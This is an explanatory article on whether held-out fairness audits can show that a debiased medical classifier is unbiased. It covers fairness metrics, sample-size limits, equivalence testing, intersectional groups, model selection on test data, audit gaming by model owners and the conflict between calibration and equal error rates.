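# Whether fairness audits on held-out test data can certify a debiased model as unbiased

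## What a held-out fairness audit measures

In a held-out fairness audit, developers or outside researchers compare how well a machine-learning model performs for different groups of people, using data that was not used to train it. The audit is the usual check on a debiased model, meaning one whose data, training or decision thresholds the developers have changed to reduce differences between groups. If the differences on the held-out data are small, people may conclude that the model is unbiased. Most of the evidence on whether that conclusion is justified comes from medicine, where a classifier that misses illness more often in one group than in another delays treatment for the people it misses.

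Researchers also call this kind of audit a disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, prefer that term because an audit in other industries is an official examination that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. They explain that results are split by group because overall accuracy can hide failures in one group. If a test set has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, a system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is still 90% accurate overall.

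Such comparisons are still far from universal in medicine. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, calls for developers to address fairness, but adherence to such guidelines has historically been very poor, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness measure.

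### Scores, thresholds and splits

A binary medical classifier sorts patients into two classes, such as those with and without pneumonia. Most such models first compute a risk score R between 0 and 1 from an X-ray, laboratory results or the patient's history, then flag the patient if R is greater than a threshold t. Lowering the threshold flags more patients who are ill but also more who are not, so a single trained model can behave like many different classifiers.

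Developers usually divide their dataset at random into three parts. They fit the model on the training split, use the validation split to compare candidate models and choose settings such as the threshold, and keep the test split for the end. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the middle part "tuning data" in its glossary because "validation" has a separate regulatory meaning. The glossary also says that test data should be independent of the other two parts, because a model can partly memorize its training cases and so perform better on them than it will on new patients. The main strength of held-out data is that the model cannot have memorized it.

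The audit needs three values for each patient in the test split: the group A, the label Y and the model's prediction Ŷ. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call measures of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on how those three values occur together, not on the patient's features or how the model works. The label comes from a reference standard, the FDA's term for the best available method of establishing a patient's true condition. The audit therefore relies on a recorded label that may not match that condition.

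### The basic measures

Comparing predictions with recorded labels gives four counts: true positives (TP, ill and flagged), false negatives (FN, ill and missed), false positives (FP, well and flagged) and true negatives (TN, well and not flagged). Two rates are calculated from these counts.

True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

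Clinicians call the true positive rate sensitivity. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, or the share of ill patients the model misses. A gap is the difference between two groups in any such measure.

Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

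Their examples came from lending, where the criterion gives people who would repay a loan an equal chance of getting one. In medicine, it gives ill people an equal chance of having their illness detected. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies it to two versions of UTICalc, which calculates a child's risk of urinary tract infection. Children who have an infection should be equally likely to get a high-risk result, whatever their race.

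Equalized odds is stricter. It requires the false positive rates to match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) measures a violation by the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two gaps, max(|TPR₀ − TPR₁|, |FPR₀ − FPR₁|).

Demographic parity leaves the label out altogether and requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

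P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity is poorly suited to diseases that are more common in one group. Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022), in *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, imagine two groups of 20 patients each, with 8 ill in one and 4 in the other, and a model that makes no mistakes. The model flags 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it fails demographic parity, but it satisfies equal opportunity because it finds every ill patient in both groups. Clinical researchers therefore tend to use equal opportunity or equalized odds.

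Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A model is calibrated within a group if, among that group's patients with a score of r, a share r turn out to have the condition:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

If a model gives 100 women a 20% risk of breast cancer, about 20 of them should have it. This property is called calibration, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) treats calibration within each group as a condition of fairness. To measure it, auditors sort a group's patients into bins by score, take the absolute difference between mean predicted risk and observed frequency in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its number of patients. The result is the group's expected calibration error. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that people cause confusion when they test calibration on the scores but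 equalized odds on the yes-or-no predictions made by applying a threshold to those scores.

### Where debiasing acts

Developers can change the data before training. If 9,000 of 10,000 training images come from one group, they can resample, drawing each of the other group's 1,000 images nine times as often so that the two groups carry equal weight. They can also add synthetic images. Ricci Lara and colleagues cite a case in which this reduced the accuracy gap of a model for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The model had been 73% accurate for light-skinned patients and 60.5% accurate for dark-skinned ones.

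During training, developers can change what the model optimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which large groups dominate. Group-robust methods instead minimize the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. Adversarial methods add a second model that predicts the patient's group from the first model's internal features, and developers train the first model to diagnose well while making the group hard to predict.

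After training, developers can adjust the decision thresholds without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose a separate threshold for each group so that error rates match, randomizing some decisions if necessary. The method requires knowing the patient's group when making a prediction. In tests on synthetic patients, Roy and colleagues found that group-specific thresholds reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48 held-out runs. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group reduced it in only 19 runs, but improved calibration more. Debiasing can therefore improve a model on one measure but not on another.

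### One audit, worked through

Take a test split with 100 ill patients in each of two groups, and compare a model before and after debiasing.

| Model | Found in group A (of 100 ill) | Found in group B (of 100 ill) | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75 | 15 points |
| Debiased | 85 | 84 | 1 point |

The improvement is large by the standard of equal opportunity. The debiased model detects nine more ill patients in group B and five fewer in group A, raising the total from 165 to 169. Ricci Lara and colleagues found that debiasing in medical imaging frequently improves results for the disadvantaged group while worsening them for another.

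Some projects decide in advance what counts as passing. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study protocol from Oman, allows the false negative rates of two groups to differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the gap is larger, the researchers will adjust the thresholds by group and evaluate again before deployment. Under that rule, the original model in the table would fail and the debiased one would pass.

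The 1-point gap applies only to the version of the model that produced these predictions, so a retrained version would need its own audit. It also applies only to the threshold used, or to the pair of thresholds if each group has its own. Hardt and colleagues show that if the scores themselves satisfy equalized odds, every threshold applied to them does too, but agreement at one threshold does not guarantee agreement at others. Draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe performance by subgroup at each operating point (threshold setting) and give confidence intervals for all estimates. The guidance is not yet final, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

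The choice of measure matters just as much. The table covers only ill patients, for whom the debiased model's true positive rates differ by 1 point. Suppose the developers closed the gap by raising group A's threshold and lowering group B's, and that each group also has 900 well patients, of whom the model flags 90 in group A and 180 in group B. The false positive rates are then 10% and 20%, so the equalized odds difference is 10 points. The model flags 17.5% of all patients in group A and 26.4% in group B, a demographic parity gap of about 9 points.

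The auditor also chooses which groups to compare. If A and B are men and women, the audit does not measure outcomes for older women or Black women separately. Barocas and colleagues describe the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

The remaining two limits lie in the data. First, "ill" in the table means ill according to the recorded label, so the 85 patients found in group A are those whom both the model and the dataset labeled ill. Second, the 200 ill patients came from particular hospitals, years, and scanners, and were selected under whatever rules the dataset used.

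### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The audit directly supports one claim, that the measured gap on the test split is small. Anyone with the predictions, labels and group memberships can repeat the calculation, which assumes only that the counts are correct.

A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs a different claim, that the gap is small in the deployment population, the people on whom the model will be used. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from a single distribution P. It defines a group's disparity as the difference between the model's expected performance in that group under P and a target value. It certifies a model by testing the hypothesis that the disparity is zero in every group examined, and the model passes if the confidence intervals contain zero. This test only concerns P, so supporting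 a claim about the deployment population at a stated confidence requires assuming that P describes that population, with the same mix of patients, severity of disease, equipment and clinical routines.

The test split must also contain enough ill patients in each group, since with 100 apiece chance alone can move the measured gap by several points. The test data must not have influenced the choice of model or threshold, and the hospital must run the model at the threshold the auditors tested. If the claim is about real illness, the recorded labels must be accurate enough that their errors do not change the comparison. Barocas and colleagues say that they assume the labels are correct. They write that if labels are wrong and nobody can determine how, the results of the evaluation "will be meaningless, no matter how carefully it was designed". To address several of these requirements, the FDA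 draft recommends keeping test data away from the developers, generally taking the data from sites that did not supply the training data, and showing that the data represent the intended patients.

Published successes in debiasing mostly support the narrower claim about what was measured. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that appeared up to November 2022. About 85% reported that debiasing had worked, but they used their own criteria and had no common threshold for success. All 35 were retrospective, and none evaluated its method in a real clinical setting.

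Calling the model unbiased is a still stronger claim. The FDA glossary describes bias in AI as a systematic deviation in predictions or outcomes for certain groups compared with others, and it does not limit bias to one pair of groups or one threshold. A small gap between two groups on one measure therefore cannot establish that a model is unbiased, although a single substantial gap can show that it is biased. Inferring that a model is unbiased from a small gap in deployment requires assuming that the auditors examined every group that matters, that their measure captures the harms patients would suffer, and that equality on that measure is the right goal. People can dispute the last assumption even when they agree on every number. Roy and colleagues note that a finding of no disparity looks the same whether the disparity is absent, the auditors checked the wrong features, or the group was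 too small for the test to detect anything.

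## How sample size and model selection limit the verdict

Even if the test split is a random sample of the deployment population and every recorded label is correct, the measured gap can differ from the true one because the sample is finite.

### The margin of error of a gap

Let p_A be the model's true positive rate for group A in the whole deployment population, and n_A the number of ill patients from that group in the test split. The model finds each of them with probability p_A, so the measured rate has the variance of a binomial proportion, p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A. The same holds for group B. Because the two groups contain different people, the variances add, and the standard error (SE) of the gap is the square root of their sum:

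SE = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

The debiased model in the earlier example found 85 of 100 ill patients in group A and 84 of 100 in group B. The standard error of the gap, estimated from these measured rates, is √(0.1275/100 + 0.1344/100), or 5.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, on either side of the estimate. The 1-point gap is therefore compatible with a true gap from 9 points in group B's favor to 11 points in group A's. With 1,000 ill patients per group and the same rates, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

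Only ill patients count toward a true positive rate, so the test split must be much larger than these numbers suggest. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) account for this by dividing the variance by the prevalence of the condition in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. At a prevalence of 10%, the 10-point margin requires 2,000 patients and the 3-point margin requires 20,000, split equally between the groups. If group B makes up only a tenth of the population, a random test split of 2,000 contains about 20 ill patients from that group, and the margin grows to roughly 17 points. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend sampling each group separately, with more patients from the group in which the measure varies more.

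They also give a formula for the total number of patients needed to detect an unacceptable gap:

n = [(z₁ + z₂)(σ_A + σ_B)/(τ − U)]²

Here τ is the true gap, U is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, and σ² in each group is p(1 − p) divided by the prevalence. The constants z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the violation. If the true rates are 85% and 75%, the prevalence is 10%, and the auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points, the audit needs about 19,600 patients. It would need only 4,900 if the auditor tolerated no gap, because the true gap would be twice as far from the limit.

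Published subgroup checks often involve far fewer people. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* reports a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. In its validation set, the model identified 10 of the 19 male non-responders (53%) and 4 of the 6 female non-responders (67%). If it had missed one more woman, the women's rate would have been 50%, below the men's. The researchers drew no conclusion about fairness. *Beyond Sarcopenia*, a study of 130 people after COVID-19, compared the sexes by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The AUC was 0.643 for one sex, with a 95% interval from 0.451 (worse than guessing) to 0.821, and 0.746 for the other, with an interval from 0.612 to 0.875. A study of surgery in US veterans has similarly wide intervals for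 women.

A sample large enough to build a model can be too small to audit it. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a dataset of 20,413 people for predicting acute kidney injury. The usual calculation for developing a model gives a minimum of 511 participants. A random sample of that size contained about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian people, and only some of them would have had a kidney injury.

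### Why a non-significant gap is not a pass

A common audit tests the hypothesis that the gap is zero and passes the model unless the test rejects it. The certification rule in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* works this way. With a small sample, the test rarely rejects that hypothesis. If the true rates are 85% and 75%, a test with 100 ill patients per group misses the gap more than half the time, and with 20 per group it misses it about seven times in eight. A developer could therefore improve the chance of passing by collecting less data.

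Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that the same test also misfires on large samples, where it flags any nonzero gap, however trivial. They recommend an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators have long used to establish that two versions of a medicine have practically the same effect. The auditor first chooses a tolerance δ, then tests these hypotheses:

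H₀: |gap| ≥ δ against H₁: |gap| < δ

The starting assumption is now that the gap is unacceptable, and the developer needs enough data to reject that assumption. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of δ and one against a gap of −δ. At a 5% significance level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: the model passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance band, fails if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise receives "insufficient information".

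The table applies their rule to measured rates of 85% and 84%, with a prevalence of 10%.

| Ill patients per group | Total patients | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Tolerance of 10 points | Tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | −7.4 to 9.4 | Pass | Insufficient information |
| 400 | 8,000 | −3.2 to 5.2 | Pass | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Pass | Pass |

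The smallest audit passes at a tolerance of 10 points, but only just. If the model had found 86 and 83 patients instead, the interval would have reached 11.4 points and the verdict would have been "insufficient information". At a tolerance of 5 points, the audit would need about 870 ill patients per group, or some 17,500 patients in all, for an 80% chance of passing, even if the true rates were both exactly 85%. Halving the tolerance again would quadruple those numbers.

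A developer who has seen an upper limit of 9.4 points has a reason to favor a tolerance of 10. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) therefore stresses that researchers must set the tolerance before collecting any data. The tolerance depends on how much harm a gap of a given size would do, so statistics cannot determine it. Singh and colleagues suggest using the disparity that existed before the model was introduced, such as the one under standard care, as a guide to what is currently acceptable.

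Some health researchers already set tolerances in advance. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* set a limit of 10 points on differences in error rates and explored adjusting the model when the differences exceeded it. But a measured gap below the limit is weaker evidence than a confidence interval entirely below it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which evaluated a system for prior authorization (an insurer's advance approval of treatment), went further by using equivalence testing and comparing the width of each confidence interval with the tolerance.

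A fairness test can tolerate some gap and still place the burden of proof on whoever alleges a violation. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) both include tests with a tolerated range, and in both the null hypothesis is that the gap lies within that range. Rejecting it shows a violation, but failing to reject it shows very little. Tang and colleagues offer a strict test for formally declaring a violation, which limits false accusations, and more sensitive tests for early warning, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. These tests suit a regulator building a case against a model. Singh and colleagues note that internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses so that they can conclude that the model is fair.

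### Many groups at once

The discussion so far has covered only two groups. Crossing two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands produces 40 cells. Including broader groups, such as all women or all Black patients over 65, brings the total to 89. A test split with 200 ill patients has an average of five ill patients in each of the 40 cells.

Auditors cannot avoid the problem by checking one attribute at a time. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that flags every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and equally likely to be ill, the true positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men.

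| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex but misses every ill Black woman. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

Their remedy is to audit a very large family of groups, defined by combinations of attributes. It cannot include every possible group, since any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They also weight each disparity by the group's size. Applied to missed illness, their criterion is

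α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α(g) is the share of all patients who belong to group g and are ill, β(g) is the difference between the group's miss rate and the overall one, and γ is the tolerance. The weighting is necessary because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people, but it makes the criterion lenient toward minorities. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 10% of its members are ill, α is 0.01. With γ set at 0.005, the group's miss rate could differ from the average by 50 points and the model would still pass.

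Although d yes-or-no attributes define at least 2^d groups, with the weighting the sample needed grows only roughly in proportion to d. The harder problem is computational. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group with a large disparity is as hard as a learning problem that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve in every case. Fast approximate methods did find such groups in their experiments, but a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because the method may have missed a group.

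Testing many groups also makes at least one error more likely. If an auditor calculates 40 independent 95% intervals, there is an 87% chance that at least one will exclude the true value. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% error allowance among the 40 groups, which makes each interval about 65% wider.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a less wasteful method that accounts for overlap between groups. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the disparity in every group. The auditor then records the largest deviation from the original results, after scaling for group size, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the margin for all groups together. In large samples, all the bounds are correct at once with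 95% probability. This guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that the family of groups is not too complex.

This supports certification in a strong sense, since the auditor limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate. For flagging groups that a model serves badly, Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They reason that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, to find groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. Earlier analyses had compared Black and white defendants. This audit of 6,781 people flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and it traced the disparity among Black defendants to the younger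 ones.

The guarantee comes with low statistical power. In one simulation with 100 held-out cases, the method certified only about 15% of the groups that should have been certified, rising to 71% with 1,600 cases. With a stricter threshold, the figures were 4% and 57%. When a small group is not certified, an auditor therefore usually still doesn't know whether the model is fair to that group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics built on hypothesis tests that reward developers for collecting more data. In medicine, getting enough data for each group can require a very large dataset. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* used more than 60,000 samples to search for groups in which a model underperforms. The smallest group it identified had over 300 patients, enough for a statistically significant result.

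### Choosing a model on the test split

All of these intervals assume that the auditors chose the model before looking at the test data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that existing statistical methods for fairness audits mostly apply to fixed prediction models. But developers often train dozens of debiased versions and keep the one with the best results.

Suppose a team has 30 versions of a model, each with a true positive rate of 85% in one group and 80% in the other, and tests them all on 100 ill patients per group. The standard error of the measured gap is about 5.4 points, so each version has roughly a 10% chance of showing a gap of less than 1 point. If the errors were independent, there would be a 95% chance that at least one version did so. The team would select that version and report a gap of under 1 point, although its true gap is 5 points. Because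 the versions share the same test patients, their errors are correlated and the selection bias is smaller, but it disappears only if the versions make identical predictions. Setting group-specific thresholds on the test split leads to the same mistake more directly, since a developer can bring the measured gap there close to zero whatever the true gap is.

Kearns and colleagues give an error bound that holds simultaneously for every model and every group in the chosen families, so it remains valid whichever model the developer picks. The bound widens as either family grows richer, so flexible models need more data for the same precision.

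A fresh test set is the simpler fix. The team chooses the model and thresholds on validation data, then evaluates that model once on patients who played no part in the choice. The expected gap in the example returns to 5 points, and the ordinary interval is valid again. But if the model fails and the team adjusts it and retests it on the same patients, the test set has become validation data. Repeated audits over time raise a related problem. A fresh sample of 100 ill patients per group also doesn't narrow the interval.

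### How well debiasing holds up on unseen data

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) showed early on, in *Debiasing classifiers*, how much a single test split can mislead. They applied three debiasing methods in nine experiments, each on a different dataset, including the Framingham Heart Study and a medical expenditure survey. They trained and tested each model on 100 different splits and compared its fairness on unseen data before and after debiasing.

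In four of the nine experiments that Agrawal and colleagues ran, including both medical ones, no debiasing method achieved full fairness on unseen data. In nearly all nine, the results varied so much that debiasing made fairness worse on many splits of the data, and an improvement on one split could vanish on another. Fairness measures were usually about ten times as uncertain as accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues traced part of this variation to group size, since the variance rises as a group becomes rarer. They also left their models at default settings, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. The variation reflects retraining as well as chance in the test data, so it overstates the uncertainty about one finished model.

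In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned about a dozen debiasing methods under a common protocol on seven image datasets, two of them collections of skin lesions. They tuned the baseline, an ordinary model without debiasing, just as carefully. Most of the specialized fairness methods did not significantly outperform it. The choice of optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training) and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, so a debiasing method may appear to succeed only because researchers neglected the baseline. The exception was data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images and often improved both accuracy and fairness.

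These results imply that the label "debiased" deserves little weight as prior evidence in an audit. An auditor who expects most debiasing to work may accept a small measured gap from a small test split as confirmation, but the results make luck about as likely an explanation as successful debiasing.

### When the owner games the audit

Selecting a model on the test split can be an innocent mistake, but a company that needs a pass may also exploit an audit's limits deliberately. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyzes a company that presents one model to the auditor and deploys another. The deployed model gives the same outputs as the first on the audited cases and different ones elsewhere. A larger sample and a tighter tolerance reduce the unfairness the company can hide this way, but no finite audit can eliminate it. Keeping the test patients secret, as the FDA's draft guidance recommends, makes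 it harder to tune a model to them in advance, but does not help once the company has seen which cases the auditor submitted.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider a model owner who falsifies answers during an audit. The audit is active, meaning that the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers instead of submitting a fixed test set. Each query contains one person from each group, and the auditor receives only the differences between the model's predictions for them, which makes the model harder to copy. To counter false answers, the auditor repeats each query with similar people and takes the most common response.

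The method works if false answers and genuine differences between the similar people together spoil fewer than half of the responses. The number of repetitions needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2β)², where β is the combined error rate, so raising β from 10% to 40% requires about 16 times as many. In a test on COMPAS data, the owner could corrupt answers with a probability of up to 40%. The error in the estimated disparity rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the owner failed to hide the disparity in any of five runs. With an alternative method that first reconstructs the model, the error rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner hid the disparity in one of five runs.

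None of the datasets was medical, and the audit measured demographic parity, so a hospital worried about missed diagnoses would need a version of the audit that uses labels. The guarantee also fails if the owner lies in most answers, or answers honestly about one model and then installs another. To rule out a swap, the hospital has to verify that it is running the model the auditor tested.

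## Whether equal error rates show that a model is unbiased

Even with unlimited test data, correct labels and an honest model owner, it is not obvious that equal error rates across groups are the right target. Suppose a model estimates every patient's risk correctly and flags anyone whose risk exceeds 50%. Group A has 500 patients at 20% risk and 500 at 80%, while Group B has 800 at 20% and 200 at 80%.

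In group A, 500 people are ill, and the model flags 400 of them (80%) as high-risk. In group B, 320 people are ill, split evenly between high and low risk, so the model flags only 160 (50%). An audit for equal opportunity would record a 30-point gap, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups and uses the same threshold for everyone. The FDA glossary's definition of bias is broad enough to include this gap, but the model's risk estimates are not wrong for anyone. The gap arises because, on the available information, half of the ill patients in B look like people who are probably well, compared with only a fifth in A.

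To find 80% of B's ill patients, the hospital would have to detect 96 more. Only one low-risk patient in five is ill, so the hospital would need to flag 480 of the 800, or 60%, and 384 of those would be false alarms. B's false positive rate would rise from about 6% to about 62%. The hospital would also treat patients with the same risk differently, flagging most of the 20%-risk patients in B and none in A. Flagging someone at 20% risk makes sense if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, the hospital should flag all the low-risk patients in both groups, which here means flagging everyone.

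### What the best possible model guarantees

Whether this happens depends on how the groups differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked through the main possibilities for a Bayes-optimal model, which gives the true probability of illness given the information it receives. They considered a group-blind version, which uses only the patient's characteristics, and a group-aware version, which also uses the patient's group.

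| How the groups differ | Does a given score mean the same risk in both groups? | Are error rates equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different characteristics, but the same risk for the same characteristics | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift: the same characteristics carry different risks | Only guaranteed if group-aware | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift: the illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Only guaranteed if group-aware | Only guaranteed if group-blind |
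| Presentation shift: the illness is equally common but looks different | Only guaranteed if group-aware | Not guaranteed |

The example above is a covariate shift. Equal error rates are guaranteed only under label shift, where they come with less accurate risk estimates. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a condition that affects 50% of one group and 10% of the other. Their settings imply that the best group-blind model, at a threshold of 0.5, correctly flags about 72% of ill people in each group and wrongly flags about 8% of well people in each. This model would pass an audit for equalized odds, yet a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 70% in the first group and 21% in the second. The best group-aware model corrects those scores but would fail the audit, because its true positive rates are 84% and 46%.

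For each type of difference, Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on 20,000 more. Adding group membership improved the risk estimates in every setting except covariate shift, where it carries no extra information, and a variant in which the model could already infer the group from other characteristics. The group-aware models were calibrated in every setting. But the improvement often raised both the true and false positive rates for a group, or lowered both, so an auditor who looked only at true positive rates could mistake a better model for a worse one.

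### Comparing similar patients

Pfohl and colleagues propose a second comparison alongside the usual one. To audit group B, the auditor weights everyone in the test data by the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics belongs to B. The weighted population then has B's mix of characteristics, and the auditor calculates

T_B = performance in group B − performance in the whole population, weighted to resemble B

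In the example, 200 of the 700 high-risk patients and 800 of the 1,300 low-risk patients belong to B, so the weights are 0.29 and 0.62. The weighted population has a true positive rate of 50%, the same as B's, so T_B is zero. The same calculation for A gives 80% for both the weighted population and A itself. The whole 30-point gap therefore comes from the different mix of patients in the two groups.

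The auditor can also weight by other variables. Weighting by the model's score, for example, tests whether group membership still predicts illness among people with the same score. In the simulations, weighting by characteristics removed the differences in prediction error only under covariate shift or when the groups' characteristics barely overlapped, as the theory predicts.

The method also gave different results for two tasks based on Californian census records. People's characteristics accounted for much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted whether someone earns over $50,000. They generally did not account for the difference when it predicted who has public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group. Neither task is a diagnosis, and the researchers did not know the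 data's true causal structure, so they could not check these explanations as they had in the simulations.

The weighted gap can also be zero when the model is bad. Suppose a model reads X-rays of small patients poorly, and most of group B is small. If the model does equally badly for small patients in group A, weighting by body size would make the gap disappear, even though a better model could have closed the unweighted gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also assume that predicting accurately for every group serves the goal of fairness, which they consider reasonable when patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone. Their method also needs representative data, because selection bias can invalidate both the weighted and unweighted comparisons.

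### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A short calculation shows that the conflict is general. Let μ be the share of a group that is ill. If the model is calibrated in that group, its average score there is also μ. Now suppose that ill people have the same average score s₁ in both groups, and well people the same average score s₀, as they must if the scores satisfy equalized odds. Then in each group

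μ = μs₁ + (1 − μ)s₀

If the illness is more common in one group, μ differs between the groups, and both equations hold only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves that an imperfect model cannot satisfy both criteria in this case.

The same tension affects yes-or-no predictions. At the common threshold in the example, 80% of the people flagged in each group are ill. Once the hospital flags 480 more people in B, the figure for B drops to 38%, so a doctor should take a flag less seriously for a patient in B.

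The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts how this conflict became a public controversy in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS. The news site ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were true, because recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants.

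How much unfairness an imperfect model must contain is the subject of an equation from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. It applies to any model that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

score gap among the ill + score gap among the well + miscalibration between groups = MSE × [P(A | ill) − P(A | well)]

Each term on the left is an average weighted most heavily where both groups are well represented. MSE is the mean squared error of the scores, and the bracket is group A's share of the ill population minus its share of the well population. In the example, the right side is 0.16 × (0.61 − 0.42), or about 0.03. Because the model is calibrated within each group, this entire amount consists of unequal scores among people with the same condition.

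A debiasing method that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one term to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern when they applied standard debiasing methods to COMPAS and other non-medical benchmark data. Because the terms can be positive or negative, large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a small total. According to the equation, more accurate prediction reduces the total without any trade-off.

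Medical researchers have settled the conflict between fairness criteria in different ways. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on calibration because many of the criteria are incompatible. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting when patients will have an event such as death, warns that equalizing error rates can require overstating or understating one group's risk. It gives more weight to ranking patients correctly, since a hospital with few beds mainly needs to know who is at greatest risk.

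### Leveling down

The hospital in the example could also reach parity by detecting fewer ill people in A. If it flagged only 62.5% of A's high-risk patients, chosen at random, A's true positive rate would fall to 50%, the same as B's.

| Policy | Ill people found in A (of 500) | Ill people found in B (of 320) | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 400 (80%) | 160 (50%) | 20% | 6% |
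| Flag more people in B | 400 (80%) | 256 (80%) | 20% | 62% |
| Flag fewer people in A | 250 (50%) | 160 (50%) | 12.5% | 6% |
| Match both error rates | 270 (54%) | 173 (54%) | 14% | 14% |

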